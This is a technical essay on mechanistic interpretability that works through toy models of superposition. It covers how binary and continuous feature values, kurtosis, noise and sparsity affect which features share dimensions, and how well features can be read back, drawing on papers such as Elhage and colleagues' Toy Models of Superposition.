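# When conclusions from discrete toy models hold for continuous neural activations

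## Features, superposition and what toy models assume

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network works from the numbers inside it. Much of their theory comes from toy models, which are small networks that they train on synthetic data or build by hand and can analyse completely. They choose the properties available for the network to represent, so they can check exactly how it represents them. In many toy models, these properties are either on or off, appear independently, are rare, and reach the network without noise. The internal states of a large language model are vectors of continuous numbers, and the properties they encode can vary in strength, occur together, carry noise and occasionally take very large values. Whether a conclusion from a toy model also holds for a large language model depends on which of these idealizations it relies on.

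### Activations and feature directions

A neural network processes an input in layers. At each layer, the state of the computation is an activation vector, a list of m numbers, where m is the layer's width. A typical layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each entry, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. Toy models usually use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A single entry of a layer with such a function is called a neuron. Most language models are transformers, which keep a running activation vector, the residual stream, for every word or word-piece of the text. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it. No nonlinear function acts on the residual stream entry by entry, so there is no particular reason to expect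 a single entry to mean anything.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, with a value for each input. "This text is in French" is a binary feature if its value is always 0 or 1, while the intensity of a colour is a continuous feature. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but did not insist on it.

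The value fᵢ of a feature enters the activation vector along a feature direction wᵢ. With d features, the activation vector is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d = Wf,

where the matrix W has the feature directions as its columns. The claim that real networks approximately follow this formula is the linear representation hypothesis. It has passed at least one test that it could have failed. Researchers had trained a transformer on move sequences from the board game Othello and found that a small nonlinear network could recover the position of the pieces from its activations, while linear readouts could not. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, suggested that the network might be using other features than black and white. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, then found that a linear readout does succeed if it looks for "the current player's colour" and "the opponent's colour", as he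 reports in a comment on the web version of Elhage and colleagues. The episode supports the hypothesis. It also means that a failed linear readout may only show that someone named the wrong features.

### Superposition and interference

A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more than m features, some feature directions must overlap, and this arrangement is superposition. Overlap need not be large, because the number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with m. But it has a cost, which appears as soon as one tries to read a feature back by projecting h onto its direction:

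wᵢ·h = ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ.

The sum on the right is the interference that the readout of feature i picks up from other active features. A readout that is a fixed weighted sum, like this one, is called linear. A threshold readout adds a cutoff and returns 0 or 1.

Interference stays tolerable only if few features are active at once. This condition is called sparsity. Each feature is nonzero with a small probability p, and k features are active on a given input. The squared overlap between random unit vectors in m dimensions averages 1/m, an estimate that *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses in its theory of large toy models. If every active feature has strength 1, the typical interference is then about √(k/m). In a layer of width m = 10,000, this is 0.1 when 100 features are active and 10 when a million are.

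Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, the observation that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Polysemanticity is well established. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 could find short descriptions that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons. Superposition is one of several possible explanations. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of polysemanticity without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron and the code is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions remain perpendicular and the features don't interfere with each other.

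For a sharper test, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, require two things of a set of features in superposition. Each feature direction must overlap with at least one other in the set, and a single decoder (any function from h back to the feature values) must recover every feature to a stated accuracy. They measure accuracy by

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the feature),

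which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the mean. If a linear decoder is accurate enough, they speak of linear superposition; if only a nonlinear one is, of nonlinear superposition.

### The tied ReLU autoencoder

The standard toy model of superposition comes from Elhage and colleagues. It compresses a vector f of d feature values into m < d dimensions and tries to rebuild it:

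h = Wf, f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training adjusts W and the biases b to make the loss

‖f − ReLU(WᵀWf + b)‖²

small on average. The original version also weights each feature's error by an "importance". The model is "tied" because the decoder reuses the encoder's matrix, so the direction that writes a feature is also the direction that reads it.

In the training data for the best-known toy model of superposition, each feature is independently zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The features are therefore continuous, contrary to a common impression. Strictly Boolean features are used in a different line of work, which constructs networks that compute logical gates with shared neurons.

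Without the ReLU, the model learns only the m most important features, however sparse the data are. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. For example, when a model has two dimensions for five features and the data are dense, it represents two features at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 90% of the time, it represents all five, each with its own direction.

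The ReLU matters because it treats positive and negative interference differently. Suppose only feature i is active. The decoder's output for some other feature j is ReLU((wⱼ·wᵢ)fᵢ + bⱼ), and the correct answer is 0. If the two directions point away from each other, the overlap is negative and the ReLU removes the interference without adding to the loss. If the overlap is positive but small, a negative bias pushes the sum below zero and the ReLU removes that interference too. On very sparse data, most inputs with any active feature have exactly one, so the single-feature case dominates the loss.

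The negative bias lowers the model's output for a feature. Lengthening the feature direction can correct this at only one feature strength, which is enough for a binary feature but not for a continuous one. Suppose the bias is −β and the squared length of the feature direction grows to 1 + β to compensate. A binary feature with value 1 is recovered exactly, since (1 + β) − β = 1. A continuous feature with value f comes back as f − β(1 − f), which is too low for every value below 1, and all values under β/(1 + β) come back as zero. With β = 0.1, a true value of 0.5 comes back as 0.45, and anything below about 0.09 comes back as zero.

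The same effect appears in wide models. Guo and colleagues split each feature value into an on/off part and a continuous strength, and derive that the leading term of the loss in these models is proportional to the variance of the strengths. Binary features have no such variance, so this term is zero and smaller terms determine the loss. The paper acknowledges that the approximation does not capture how the width needed to represent every feature changes with the same variance.

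### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition is simple enough to solve by hand. Two independent features share a single number,

h = f₁ − f₂,

and the decoder returns ReLU(h) for f₁ and ReLU(−h) for f₂. This is the tied autoencoder with W = [1, −1] and no bias. Since the two directions are exact opposites, the pair is called antipodal.

Take binary features first, each equal to 1 with probability p. If neither is active, h = 0 and both readings are correct. If only f₁ is active, h = 1, and if only f₂ is, h = −1; both readings are again correct. The decoder fails only when both are active, because then h = 0 and it returns two zeros. That happens with probability p², and each feature's squared error is then 1. The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so, as Shi and colleagues work out,

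R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This tends to 1 as the features become rarer. The best R² a linear decoder can achieve is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Half the variance of h comes from f₁ and half from f₂, so this R² is 1/2 for every p. The same result holds for any two independent features with equal, finite variance, whether or not they are binary.

If the active values are instead uniform between 0 and 1, the decoder is still exact whenever at most one feature is active. When both are active and f₁ is larger, the decoder returns f₁ − f₂ for the first feature and 0 for the second. In general, when both are active, each reading is too low by min(f₁, f₂). The mean square of the smaller of two uniform values is 1/6, so the squared error per feature is p²/6, compared with p² in the binary case. The variance is now p/3 − p²/4, so R² = 1 − 2p/(4 − 3p).

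| p | ReLU decoder, binary values | ReLU decoder, uniform values | Best linear decoder, either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.889 | 0.946 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.571 | 0.806 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

By this measure continuous features are easier to store, but the score does not show that the kind of error also changes. With binary features, h = 1 and h = −1 each have a single explanation, and only h = 0 is ambiguous. With continuous features, h = 0 means, with probability one, that neither feature is active, but the other values become ambiguous. For example, h = 0.3 could come from f₁ = 0.3 alone or from f₁ = 0.9 and f₂ = 0.6. For p = 0.1, the chance that both features are active given h = 0.3 is about 7%. No decoder can tell these cases apart with certainty, because h does not contain the information needed to do so.

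The values the features take also affect whether the antipodal code is better than giving the whole dimension to f₁ and always guessing the mean of f₂. The antipodal code has the lower total error when p is below 1/3 for binary features and below 4/7 for uniform ones. Training may find neither code. Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, solved the two-feature model exactly (leaving out the biases) in a comment on Elhage and colleagues' paper. He found a further solution when features are common and equally important, in which both weights are positive and close to 1/√2, so the network blurs the two features together.

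### Five assumptions

Toy models differ in what they idealize, and a result may lean on one assumption and not on another. Five are worth keeping apart.

1. Binary values. Every feature is 0 or 1. The Boolean circuit constructions assume this, and so does the main experiment of Prieto and colleagues, whose features record whether a word occurs in a passage. The 2022 autoencoder does not. Binary values leave a gap between "off" and "on" in which a threshold can sit.

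2. No noise. The activation vector is exactly Wf. Shi and colleagues write the general case as h = Wf + ξ, where ξ stands for noise or structure that the features leave out; the 2022 model sets ξ to zero. In the two-feature example with at most one feature active, cutoffs at 1/2 and −1/2 recover binary values perfectly as long as the noise stays below 1/2 in size. A continuous value simply shifts by the amount of the noise, and nothing marks the result as wrong.

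3. Independent features. The p² in the example is the probability that two independent features are active together. If two binary features were always active together, h would be 0 on every input and the code would store nothing. If they were never active together, the decoder would make no errors, whether the values were binary or continuous. Elhage and colleagues use independent features by default, with side experiments on sets of features that switch on together or exclude each other.

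4. One direction per feature. A feature contributes fᵢwᵢ, so doubling its value doubles its contribution and changes nothing else. A network could instead bend a quantity around a curve, or pack numbers together nonlinearly. Elhage and colleagues give an example of such packing: round one number to a coarse grid and store a second number in the gaps between grid points. On dense uniform data a continuous approximation of this scheme beats linear compression even with a grid of three steps. They doubt that networks use it widely, since most of a network's computation is linear and would first have to unpack the numbers.

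5. Bounded size. No value exceeds 1 in the 2022 model, so one active feature can disturb another's readout by at most the overlap between them. Without a bound, an overlap of 0.05 and a feature of strength 10 add 0.5 to the readout, enough to reach a cutoff halfway between 0 and 1. The uniform distribution was a convenience. A footnote in the paper calls it arbitrary and names exponential and power-law distributions as equally natural, and neither of those has an upper limit.

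Sparsity is missing from the list because nearly all of these models share it. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that it also restricts what can count as a feature. Every book has a language, so "language" is not a sparse feature, but "is in Hindi" is. A theory that needs sparse features must therefore split the variable "language" into many yes-or-no properties, which introduces binary values without anyone having explicitly assumed them.

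### What it means for a result to carry over

A toy-model result can hold in a real network as a qualitative phenomenon, as a quantitative law or as a mechanism. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A qualitative phenomenon carries over if the same kind of thing happens, and a quantitative law carries over if the same formula or constant holds. In the two-feature example, sharing a dimension is beneficial once the features are rare enough, whether their values are binary or uniform. But changing only the distribution of values moves the threshold for sharing from 1/3 to 4/7. The limit of 1/2 on linear decoders stays the same under that change. The activation function can also affect quantities. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the 2022 experiments, the boundaries between storing a feature alone, sharing its dimension and dropping it looked quite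 different under different activation functions.

A mechanism carries over if the effect has the same cause in real networks as in the toy model. This is the hardest of the three to establish, and the essay on polysemanticity questions whether the 2022 model has the mechanism right. The model's loss penalizes all positive interference that gets past the ReLU, whereas real networks are presumably unaffected by interference below some size. As evidence, the essay cites a Google DeepMind finding that sparse autoencoders, which are tools for extracting features from activations, worked better when they rounded small values to zero. This evidence is indirect, because a better extraction tool need not copy what the network's next layer does, and the essay notes that the DeepMind researchers did not interpret their result this way. The essay also questions the mechanism in the Boolean alternative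 of Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024), which does round away small interference, because the functions inside real networks are unlikely to resemble simple logical circuits.

Elhage and colleagues wrote of their main findings that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition itself to carry over, along with the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons and perhaps a link to adversarial examples (inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors). They were much less sure about the geometric arrangements and the course of training. Their evidence was that the toy models matched several observations of real networks. Real networks contain polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as clean ones. These neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, where features are plausibly rarer. They are also very common in the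 first layers of language models, where the network may have to distinguish many rare senses of the same word-piece. These matches are all qualitative, and none shows that superposition is the cause, since polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

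## How the distribution of feature values decides which features share dimensions

After training, each feature in the 2022 autoencoder has its own dimension, shares dimensions with other features, or has no direction. The outcome depends on how much the feature matters to the loss, how often it is active, and what values it takes when active.

### Phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes for two features in one dimension. They fixed the importance of one feature at 1, varied the importance of the other from 0.1 to 10, and varied the probability p that a feature is active from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They also calculated which of three codes has the lowest loss: storing only the first feature (W = [1, 0]), storing only the second (W = [0, 1]), or the antipodal code (W = [1, −1]).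 The trained and calculated maps both have sharp borders, because the loss curves of two codes cross there and the best code switches directly from one to the other.

The distribution of values moves these borders. Suppose the second feature has importance I, no greater than 1. For binary features, the antipodal code has a loss of (1 + I)p², while dropping the second feature and guessing its mean has a loss of I·p(1 − p). Sharing is therefore better when

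p < I/(1 + 2I).

If the active values are uniform between 0 and 1, the same comparison gives p < 4I/(2 + 5I). When the two features are equally important, the limit on p is 1/3 for binary features and 4/7 for uniform ones, as in the two-feature example. When the second feature is a tenth as important, the limits fall to 0.083 and 0.16. Uniform features can therefore be active about twice as often as binary features and still share a dimension.

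### Polygons and feature capacity

With more features, the shared arrangements become more varied. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As the features became rarer, the models stored more of them, and the number of dimensions per stored feature fell unevenly. It stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, where the features formed antipodal pairs.

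To see how much room a single feature takes up, one can compare the length of its direction with its overlaps:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The sum includes j = i, so Cᵢ is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all others and smaller for one that overlaps with them. Elhage and colleagues called this quantity the feature's dimensionality, and *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls it capacity. In an antipodal pair, each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In an equilateral triangle, the overlaps are −1/2, so the capacity is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The same calculation gives 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism (eight points in three dimensions). The capacities in the trained models clustered at these fractions.

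The capacities of all features add up to at most m, the width of the layer. Scherlis and colleagues prove this using the matrix G = WᵀW, which contains all dot products between feature directions. Its rows lie in a space of r ≤ m dimensions. If we scale each row to length 1, the capacity of feature i is the square of the i-th entry of row i. The i-th entry of any unit vector in this space is at most the length of the projection of the i-th coordinate unit vector onto the space. The squares of these lengths add up to r, so the capacities add up to at most r ≤ m.

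Capacity is limited, and several arrangements of features can use all of it. In two dimensions, five features in a pentagon each get 2/5 of a dimension, while four features in two antipodal pairs each get 1/2. Elhage and colleagues trained models with five features in two dimensions and p = 0.05, and the features formed a regular pentagon. When the researchers made one feature rarer, the other four moved toward it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly to two antipodal pairs, with no direction for the rare feature. Gradient descent often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so they had to train each model several times and keep the best result.

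Capacity measures how the feature directions are arranged, not how well a decoder can recover the features. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between a feature and its readout wᵢ·h. Each feature in an antipodal pair therefore has capacity 1/2, the highest squared correlation a linear decoder can achieve, even when a ReLU decoder does much better.

Elhage and colleagues found the polygons in some ways "too elegant to be true", and later work on wide models gives their doubts some support. *The Persian Rug* (2024) analyses the same kind of autoencoder in the limit of very many inputs, using data in which all features are statistically interchangeable. Large models reliably learn a solution whose loss depends only on the large-scale statistics of the weights, so in that limit it makes little difference to the loss whether a particular feature belongs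 to a triangle or a pentagon.

### A model in which kurtosis decides

The autoencoder's loss is hard to analyse because of the ReLU. Scherlis and colleagues replaced it with a square and changed the task from storage to computation. In their model the features x₁, …, x_d are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and all have the same distribution. The target is a single number, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has m < d neurons. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output adds up the results:

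ŷ = ‖Wx‖² + b = Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ² + 2 Σ_{i<j} (wᵢ·wⱼ) xᵢxⱼ + b.

The target contains no products of different features, so the second sum is pure interference. The constant b cancels the average error. Since the features are independent, the remaining terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. The variance of xᵢxⱼ is 1. The variance of xᵢ² is κ − 1, where κ is the kurtosis, the fourth moment of a centred variable divided by its squared variance. The expected squared error is therefore

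L = (κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 4 Σ_{i<j} (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

Kurtosis multiplies the loss from representing a feature too weakly but doesn't change the loss from interference. When kurtosis is high, a network can lower its total loss by representing more features, even though they interfere with each other.

A model with two equally important features and one neuron shows when sharing lowers the loss. If the neuron represents only one feature, the loss is κ − 1. If it represents both equally, the best squared weight is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) and the loss is 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Sharing therefore gives a lower loss exactly when κ is greater than 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian.

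Scherlis and colleagues show that the same threshold holds for any number of features and neurons. The reduction in loss from a little more capacity for feature i is proportional to

[(κ − 1)vᵢ / (2 + (κ − 3)Cᵢ)]².

If κ is above 3, the benefit of adding capacity to a feature shrinks as its capacity grows, so spreading capacity over many features can be better. If κ is below 3, the benefit grows, and the best network gives a full dimension to each of the m most important features and none to the rest. If κ is exactly 3, the benefit is constant, and when all features are equally important, any division that uses all the available capacity is equally good.

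Above the threshold, a feature's importance vᵢ still affects whether it shares a dimension. The width sets a cutoff λ. Features with vᵢ > λ get their own dimension, those with vᵢ < 2λ/(κ − 1) get none, and those in between share. The most important feature that shares can therefore be up to (κ − 1)/2 times as important as the least important one that shares.

Scherlis and colleagues also give a rule for sparse features. If a feature is nonzero with probability p and its nonzero values have mean zero, its kurtosis is 1/p times the kurtosis of those nonzero values. The table applies these formulas to several distributions.

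| Feature values | Kurtosis | Sharing lowers the loss | Range of importance that shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on −1 to 1, always active | 1.8 | never | none |
| Gaussian, always active | 3 | never | none |
| −1 or 1 with probability p, else 0 | 1/p | if p < 1/3 | factor of 4.5 at p = 0.1 |
| Uniform on −1 to 1 with probability p, else 0 | 9/(5p) | if p < 0.6 | factor of 8.5 at p = 0.1 |
| Gaussian with probability p, else 0 | 3/p | if p < 1 | factor of 14.5 at p = 0.1 |
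| Laplace, always active | 6 | always | factor of 2.5 |

A Laplace variable, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, is the clearest case where sharing helps without sparsity in the usual sense. It is never exactly zero, yet sharing reduces the loss from 5 to about 2.9 in the example with one neuron. A Laplace variable is usually small and occasionally large. The largest tenth of its values, ignoring sign, accounts for 60% of its variance, compared with 44% for a Gaussian and 27% for a uniform variable. Sharing helps in this model when two features are seldom large on the same input, which can result from either exact zeros or a heavy tail. The argument requires a finite fourth moment, which some very heavy-tailed distributions lack.

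### Why the threshold of 3 does not transfer

The fourth moment appears in this loss because the network computes squares and the error is then squared again. A linear autoencoder with the same features has the expected loss

Σᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + 2 Σ_{i<j} (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

which contains no kurtosis. It is exactly half the quadratic model's loss at κ = 3 with every vᵢ = 1. A linear autoencoder is therefore always at the point where sharing brings no gain, whatever the distribution of its features.

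The ReLU autoencoder depends on the distribution of feature values, but not through kurtosis alone. A binary feature that is on with probability p has kurtosis 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3. For rare features, this exceeds 3 only when p is below about 0.21, yet the antipodal code is already better than a dedicated dimension at p = 0.3. Kurtosis is also the same, about 8.1, for a feature that is on 10% of the time and one that is off 10% of the time. The antipodal code works well for features of the first kind but fails for the second, because two features sharing a dimension would usually be active together and cancel. Shi and colleagues say that applying the threshold to another model requires specifying the relevant moment, the centring and the objective.

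The qualitative picture is more robust. Scherlis and colleagues trained versions of their model with ReLU and with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, in both the network and the target. In both versions, features jumped straight from no capacity to a full dimension when sparsity was mild, and passed through a range of shared capacities when it was stronger. The overall pattern was similar in the 2022 autoencoder, but the details differed greatly. Under the quadratic theory, with six features in three dimensions, a feature 2.5 times as important as the other five always gets its own dimension. In the autoencoder, features still shared dimensions when they were orders of magnitude more important than the rest.

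The two models also differ in geometry. Scherlis and colleagues prove that any arrangement that uses the whole capacity budget divides the features into mutually perpendicular groups, with the directions in each group spread evenly over that group's dimensions. The autoencoder tends to form many small groups, which are the pairs and polygons, while the quadratic model puts all sharing features into one large group. A researcher could therefore choose axes for the autoencoder that each mix only a few features, whereas every axis in the quadratic model mixes many. Models that share dimensions for similar reasons can thus differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret.

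### How many features fit in two dimensions

In the kurtosis calculation, a sparse Gaussian variable crosses the threshold sooner than a sparse ±1 variable, so sharing dimensions starts to lower the average loss sooner. This doesn't show that a layer can store more continuous features accurately. Binary features have an advantage in accurate storage, because a cutoff between 0 and 1 removes interference without erasing genuine small values.

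Two toy models seem to show the effect. The 2022 autoencoder, with uniform feature values, stores about five features in two dimensions. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same architecture on a fixed set of T examples instead of unlimited data. Each example had 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, and was scaled to length 1. With large training sets, the model again arranged five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. With small sets, the feature directions looked disordered, but the activation vectors of the T training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network had memorized whole examples, each with a dimensionality of 2/T. This pattern lasted until about 700 examples in the original runs and about 100 in Adam Jermyn's replication.

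A memorized example resembles a binary feature, since the current input either is that example or is not. Many binary features can fit in two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of a regular polygon. With T features, the unit vectors of neighbours have overlap c = cos(2π/T). If every direction has squared length 1/(1 − c) and every bias is −c/(1 − c), then when one feature is active, its output is exactly 1 and its neighbours' outputs are exactly 0. This works for any T. For T = 20, the squared length is about 20.4 and the bias about −19.4, so the output is a small difference between large numbers. Henighan and colleagues note that the number of examples the model can memorize this way is unlimited only if its arithmetic is infinitely precise.

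The same weights work poorly for continuous features, because the bias erases every value below c. This cutoff is 0.31 for the pentagon but 0.95 for the 20-sided polygon, which loses nearly the whole range of values.

The comparison between the two experiments has a serious confound, however. Independent features sometimes occur together, but two memorized examples never do, because each input is a single example. If two neighbouring binary features in the 20-cornered polygon are active at once, the readout for each is about 20 instead of 1. So the dense packing of memorized examples depends as much on their never occurring together as on their being binary.

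We can separate the two factors by assuming that continuous features also never occur together and have values uniform between 0 and 1, then choosing the best length and bias for each regular polygon. Measured by the reduction in mean squared error, a square recovers the equivalent of 4 complete features, a pentagon 4.8, and a polygon with seven corners 5.3, which is the maximum. With twenty corners, the total falls to about 5.0. Binary features under the same conditions have no such limit. Variation in strength is therefore enough by itself to keep the useful number of features in two dimensions small, at least with this decoder.

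In a language model, some features are closer to the discrete case and others to the continuous one. Word pairs such as "social security" are nearly ideal for dense packing because each is either present or absent, and two different pairs cannot end at the same position in a text. Whether a text is in French is also a binary property, but a network may have to accumulate many small clues to determine it, in which case the feature's internal value behaves like a continuous measure of evidence.

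### Mixing without a shortage of width

In the cases so far, features shared dimensions because there were fewer dimensions than features. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show that neurons can also come to represent several unrelated features when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity, and trace it to random starting weights combined with either regularization (an extra penalty during training) or noise in the neurons.

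*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier post by the group, explains the regularization case. The model is a tied autoencoder with d features, at least as many neurons, a ReLU on the output and no biases. Every training input has exactly one active feature, with value 1. The loss includes a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations, with strength λ. Let wᵢ be the vector of feature i's weights across the neurons. Ignoring constant factors, the reconstruction loss increases a weight of size |w| in this vector at a rate of (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)|w|, while the penalty reduces it at the constant rate λ. Weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) therefore grow and smaller ones shrink. This threshold rises as the length of wᵢ approaches 1, until only one neuron still has a nonzero weight for the feature, usually the one that happened to have the largest weight at the start.

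Two features have the same winning neuron with probability 1/m, so the d(d − 1)/2 pairs produce about d²/(2m) collisions on average. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one has to move elsewhere. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU separates the features perfectly, so neither has to move. About half of the collisions have opposite signs, which leaves roughly d²/(4m) mixed neurons. A layer with 1,000 features would have about 250 mixed neurons if it had 1,000 neurons in total, and two or three if it had 100,000. The group's experiments matched the predicted trend.

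A pair of opposite directions can recover a single active feature of any positive strength, so the result does not require binary values. However, it requires that features never occur together. A commenter on the post objected that if features were active independently and often enough, mixed neurons would probably disappear, because sharing would then have a downside. According to the reply, most unrelated features very rarely co-occur in practice, but the effect should be measured.

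In the noise case, the distribution of the noise matters. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, found that training networks to handle random noise adds three implicit terms to the loss, which lead to neurons that fire sparsely. But in an autoencoder whose hidden layer is linear, independent Gaussian noise of equal size on every neuron cannot have this effect. Such noise looks the same in every direction, so nothing favours putting a feature on a single neuron over spreading it across many. For symmetric, independent noise ξ with variance σ² and kurtosis κ_ξ, the fourth moment of the noise in a readout is

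σ⁴[3‖w‖⁴ + (κ_ξ − 3) Σₐ wₐ⁴],

where wₐ is the readout's weight on neuron a. Only the second term depends on how the weights are spread over neurons, and it vanishes for Gaussian noise. Noise that is always +σ or −σ has kurtosis 1 and does single out the neurons. A nonlinear function on each hidden neuron would single them out as well, whatever the noise.

Widening a layer until every feature has its own dimension removes the need for superposition, but it does not reliably remove incidental mixing until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. For incidental mixing, the post instead suggests splitting a mixed neuron by copying it, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training, in the hope that each copy ends up with one of the two features.

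## Reading values back under noise and large activations

A later layer can use a stored feature only if it can recover the feature's value from dimensions that other features also use. Its reading contains interference from those features and, in a real network, noise. A cutoff can completely remove small errors of either kind when the feature is binary, but no rule that uses only that feature's reading can do so when the feature is continuous.

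### Binary and continuous values under the same interference

In a layer with m = 1,000 dimensions where every feature has a random direction of length 1, two directions typically overlap by about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.032, with either sign. If k = 10 features are active, each with value 1, the typical interference is √(k/m) = √(10/1000) = 0.1.

If the features are binary, a cutoff at 0.5 misreads an inactive feature only when the interference exceeds 0.5, which is five standard deviations. If we treat the interference as Gaussian, the probability of this is about 3 in 10 million. An active feature receives interference from only nine others, so the cutoff misses it even less often, about 7 times in 100 million. In all other cases, the cutoff removes the interference and returns the feature's exact value. These rates are per feature, so a layer with 100,000 features would produce at least one false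 positive on about 3% of inputs, and a layer with a million features on about a quarter of them.

A continuous feature keeps its error of 0.1. If errors can reach size e in either direction, the true values x − e and x + e can both produce the reading x. These values are 2e apart, so any value that a decoder returns for this reading is off by at least e in one of the two cases. Shrinking every reading toward the average helps only slightly. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best linear shrinkage lowers the typical error from 0.1 to about 0.094.

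A cutoff can still reset inactive continuous features to zero, but it also erases genuine values below the cutoff. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) explains that no linear readout can reconstruct every value exactly when there are more features than dimensions, but a cutoff on such a readout can still identify exactly which features are active. Vompa's guarantee for finding the active features, in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (2026), requires a known minimum active value greater than the sum of the largest errors on active and inactive features. A feature whose strength can fall smoothly to zero has no such minimum.

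A feature with a few distinct levels falls between the two cases. With levels at 0, 0.5 and 1, the same interference causes the middle level to be misread about 1.2% of the time. With eleven levels spaced 0.1 apart, each level except the lowest and highest is misread about 62% of the time. To restore the margin of five standard deviations, the layer would need 4,000 dimensions for three levels and 100,000 for eleven.

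Noise also affects the two kinds of feature differently. Suppose each of the 1,000 coordinates carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A readout along a direction of length 1 picks up the same amount of noise, which raises the total error from 0.1 to √(0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.14. This increases the error on a continuous value by about 40%, but it increases the cutoff's failure rate about 700-fold, to 2 in 10,000. Binary values are therefore very reliable when the margin is wide, but quickly become less so as it narrows.

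The cutoff matters even more for accuracy averaged over all inputs. With 100,000 features, each is active on one input in 10,000, so its variance is only about 0.0001. The raw readout has an interference variance of 0.01 on every input, a hundred times as much. A better linear decoder barely helps. According to a bound from Shi and colleagues, every linear decoder leaves at least a fraction 1 − m/d of the total variance unexplained when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. That fraction is 99% here and 50% for the antipodal pair. With the cutoff, binary features reach an R² of about 0.997.

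### How much directions have to overlap

Training cannot find directions with much smaller overlaps on average than random ones. The Welch bound states that among d vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair has an overlap of size

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1))) or more.

The expression under the root is also a lower limit on the average squared overlap. The proof uses the matrix WᵀW, whose off-diagonal entries are the overlaps. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is therefore at least d²/m, the value it takes when m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. The diagonal entries contribute d to that sum, so the squares of the d(d − 1) overlaps add up to at least d²/m − d. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions,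 the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.0315, compared with 0.0316 for random directions.

Borobia and colleagues show that the same limit holds for any linear readout that returns each feature at its correct strength, even if it reads features along different directions from those used to write them. In their measurements, random codes came within 0.05% of the limit, so being close to it is not evidence that training has found an efficient arrangement.

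They also examined 40 matrices from trained systems: 24 decoders of sparse autoencoders and 16 output matrices from the feed-forward layers of a language model. Under the best linear readout, the average squared interference was 0.6% to 20% above the limit. Autoencoders they trained the same way on a randomly initialized model were only 0.4% to 0.7% above it, so most of the excess must come from what the models had learned. An excess of 20%, spread evenly, would raise the interference in the example from 0.10 to 0.11, which would make the cutoff fail about nine times as often.

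### Worst cases and typical cases

A feature can have a direction in activation space without being easy to read. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the first property linear representation and the second linear accessibility. They ask how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear readout to recover every feature to within ε, on every input with at most k active features and with all values between −1 and 1. They prove that a width proportional to k² log d is enough and that

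(k² / log k) · log(d/k)

is necessary, up to constants that depend on ε.

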